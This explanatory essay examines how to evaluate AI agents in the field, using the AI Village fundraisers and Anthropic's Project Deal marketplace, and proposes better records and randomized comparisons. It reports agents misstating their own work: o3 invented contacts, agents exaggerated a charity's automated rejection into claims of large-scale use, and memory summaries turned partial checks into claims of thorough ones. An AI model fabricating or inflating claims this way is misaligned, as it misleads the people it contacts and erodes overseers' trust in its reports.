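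The AI Village started with four agents working two hours a day. By the end of 2025 the organisers had tried 19 models, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* They retired Grok 4 because it couldn't use the tools, and o3 because it kept spreading false information. A retired agent can return with its memory intact. By August 2026 the Village had 27 agents working eight hours a day, according to *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* by Kozobarich, who followed it as an outside observer.

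The Village keeps old models on when new ones arrive, which allows some comparisons under shared conditions. For one goal, the agents built a museum about their year. Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 8. Both worked with the same other agents at the same time, so changes in those agents or in the public don't explain the gap.

However, their memories could explain part of it. There is only one copy of each model, each with its own history. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a series of faults in the software it was using and began treating wrong clicks as faults too. Tekofsky acknowledges that a fresh copy might not have developed this habit.

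### How a claim passes from one session to the next

An agent in the Village starts each session by reading its goal, recent messages and memory file. It then takes one action at a time. After 40 actions, it decides what to add to the file. When the file gets too long, the agent writes a shorter version and continues from that.

Kozobarich found that repeated summaries of an agent's memory tend to keep its conclusions but lose the doubts attached to them. An agent may read in its memory that it checked a document thoroughly when it had looked at only part of it. During a session it can often catch such a mistake by going back to its action log, but after several summaries only the conclusion remains.

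One claim became more exaggerated as the agents stored it in memory and reused it. The agents had built a website to help people check which benefits they could get, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents treated the reply as a sign of approval and recorded it as something to mention in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

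An agent's memory can also preserve a false accusation against another agent. During a game with hidden saboteurs, the agents voted out Claude Code after a technical failure. The next day, an organiser explained that the failure had been real. The agents let their vote stand, and one recorded that Claude Code had falsely claimed to have technical problems. If that agent later refuses to cooperate with Claude Code because of the note, an evaluator who sees only the new session could wrongly attribute the refusal to the agent's underlying model.

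False claims also spread through the group chat. When o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents believed it, and the group lost more than eight hours. A test of any other agent during those hours would have measured how well it worked with o3 as much as its own competence.

### The same fundraiser a year later

The Village's agents raised money for charity in 2025 and again in 2026. The first group raised about $2,000, and the second, built on newer and generally more capable models, raised $510 (Tekofsky, 2026, *More capable AI, less money raised*). The organisers planned a similar number of working hours for both groups, but much else differed.

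| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with Kimi K2.6 added in the last days |
| People in the group chat | Yes, and they helped the agents | No |
| Promotion | Mainly reached people following the project | Mostly addressed to other AI agents |
| Public | Had not seen an AI-run fundraiser | Had seen one, and many people now used agents at work |

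Let J(a, y) be the amount that a group of agents a raises under the conditions of year y, including the rules and the public. The change is then

J(new, 2026) − J(old, 2025) = [J(new, 2026) − J(old, 2026)] + [J(old, 2026) − J(old, 2025)].

The left side is about −$1,490. The first bracket is the effect of replacing the old agents, and the second is the effect of everything else that changed. Nobody measured J(old, 2026), the amount the old agents would have raised in 2026, so we can't tell how much each effect contributed. Replacing the old agents increased the amount raised by $210 if J(old, 2026) was $300, but reduced it by $990 if J(old, 2026) was $1,500.

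The new models are probably not the main cause. They produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and Tekofsky considers their work more impressive than that of their predecessors. They did worse on social media, where GPT-5.4 got barely ten Twitter followers after Claude 3.7 Sonnet had attracted hundreds. But the two models ran in different years, and people may have become less willing to follow an AI account.

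The mix of agents and their recent history may have mattered more. They had just spent a week on websites where AI agents talk to one another, and they kept using those sites during the fundraiser. On one small blogging site, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Kozobarich saw agents get sidetracked in another way during a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, probably the same one. The agents put more effort into making the campaign easy to verify than into finding donors, because people might not trust them with money. The organisers had also barred the agents from contacting strangers, which was part of the reason the campaign reached fewer people.

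Tekofsky attributes the 2026 result mainly to a loss of public interest. People watching the project had been the main donors in 2025, and fewer were interested a year later. This is plausible, but an AI fundraiser was no longer new and viewers could no longer join the chat, and the totals can't show which of these mattered more. The totals are also so small that one more gift of $500 would have nearly doubled the 2026 result.

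The organisers could still estimate the missing term by running a fundraiser with the old models under the 2026 rules, if they can get those models. Opening the chat for a later fundraiser would help show how much the helpers contributed. But no one can now test the new agents on a public that has never seen an AI fundraiser.

### Project Deal

Agents are easier to compare when the organiser can run several copies of the same market at once. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes such an experiment, which the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then advertised the items, haggled and agreed on prices without consulting anyone.

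Four markets ran in parallel with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One market was real, and participants learned which one only after answering a survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and people then exchanged the goods.

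The table compares people represented by Opus with people represented by Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model had no effect.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
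| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price differences were large relative to typical prices, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold the same ruby for $35. How people told their agents to negotiate mattered less. After Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices, telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect.

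An agent's advantage on price comes at its counterpart's expense. If the two effects are additive, moving both the buyer and the seller from Haiku to Opus changes the price by $2.68 − $2.45, or 23 cents. Someone who upgrades first can therefore gain a few dollars per deal, but most of that gain disappears once everyone has upgraded. The figures come from markets split about equally between the two models, so they may not apply to one Haiku user surrounded by Opus agents.

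Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not notice their disadvantage. Haiku users rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 and Opus users at 4.05, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. But the direct comparison covers only 28 people, who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If 70% of all people would prefer the Opus results, a sample of 28 would give a statistically significant result only about half the time. The disadvantage was therefore not obvious, but some people may have sensed it.

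None of the Haiku deals took effect, either. People judged lists of hypothetical purchases instead of goods they had paid for, and the market lasted only a week. A person who used the same agent for a year might compare prices with friends and switch to a better agent.

### Records that would make field evidence more useful

Field observation can reveal reactions that nobody thought to include in an experiment, such as the public losing interest. It is much weaker at identifying causes, because several things usually change at once and the observer cannot repeat events under different conditions. Better records would remove some of this uncertainty with little extra effort.

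| Record | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Date of every change to an agent's model, tools, instructions or settings | When did each petrol station start using software? |
| Maker and version of each counterpart | Did rival stations use the same program? |
| Dated copies of each agent's memory | Did a habit come from the model or from its notes? |
| When people could step in, and what they did | How much did helpers in the chat add to the 2025 fundraiser? |
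| Source of each payment or deal | Did donors come from the project's followers or from new promotion? |

Companies may not want to reveal whose software they use. A regulator could give each product and version a code number and publish only the code, which would show whether two rivals use the same version of the same product. German petrol stations already report every price change, so they could include the code in those reports. The code wouldn't show what a program learned after installation, so operators of software that learns would also have to save copies of its state from time to time.

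Evaluators need a comparison group as well as records. A company that plans to upgrade anyway can create one by choosing at random which markets upgrade first. Suppose margins rise from 8.0 to 9.5 cents in the markets that upgrade and from 8.0 to 9.0 in those that wait. The upgrade then accounts for only 0.5 cents of the 1.5-cent rise. The company should assign whole markets rather than individual sellers, since a seller that has not upgraded may still react to a neighbour that has. The second group also needs to wait long enough for any effect to appear. If every station had upgraded within six months, the petrol station study would have had no comparison group left by the time margins rose.

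A project like the Village can keep at least one old agent in every repeat of a task, with a copy of its original memory, to check whether the conditions have changed. Some goals can also be repeated in full because they don't depend on an audience. When the agents competed to play the most video games, they copied one another's choices after seeing in the chat which games were going well. The organisers reran the contest without the shared chat, and each agent stuck with the first game it picked.
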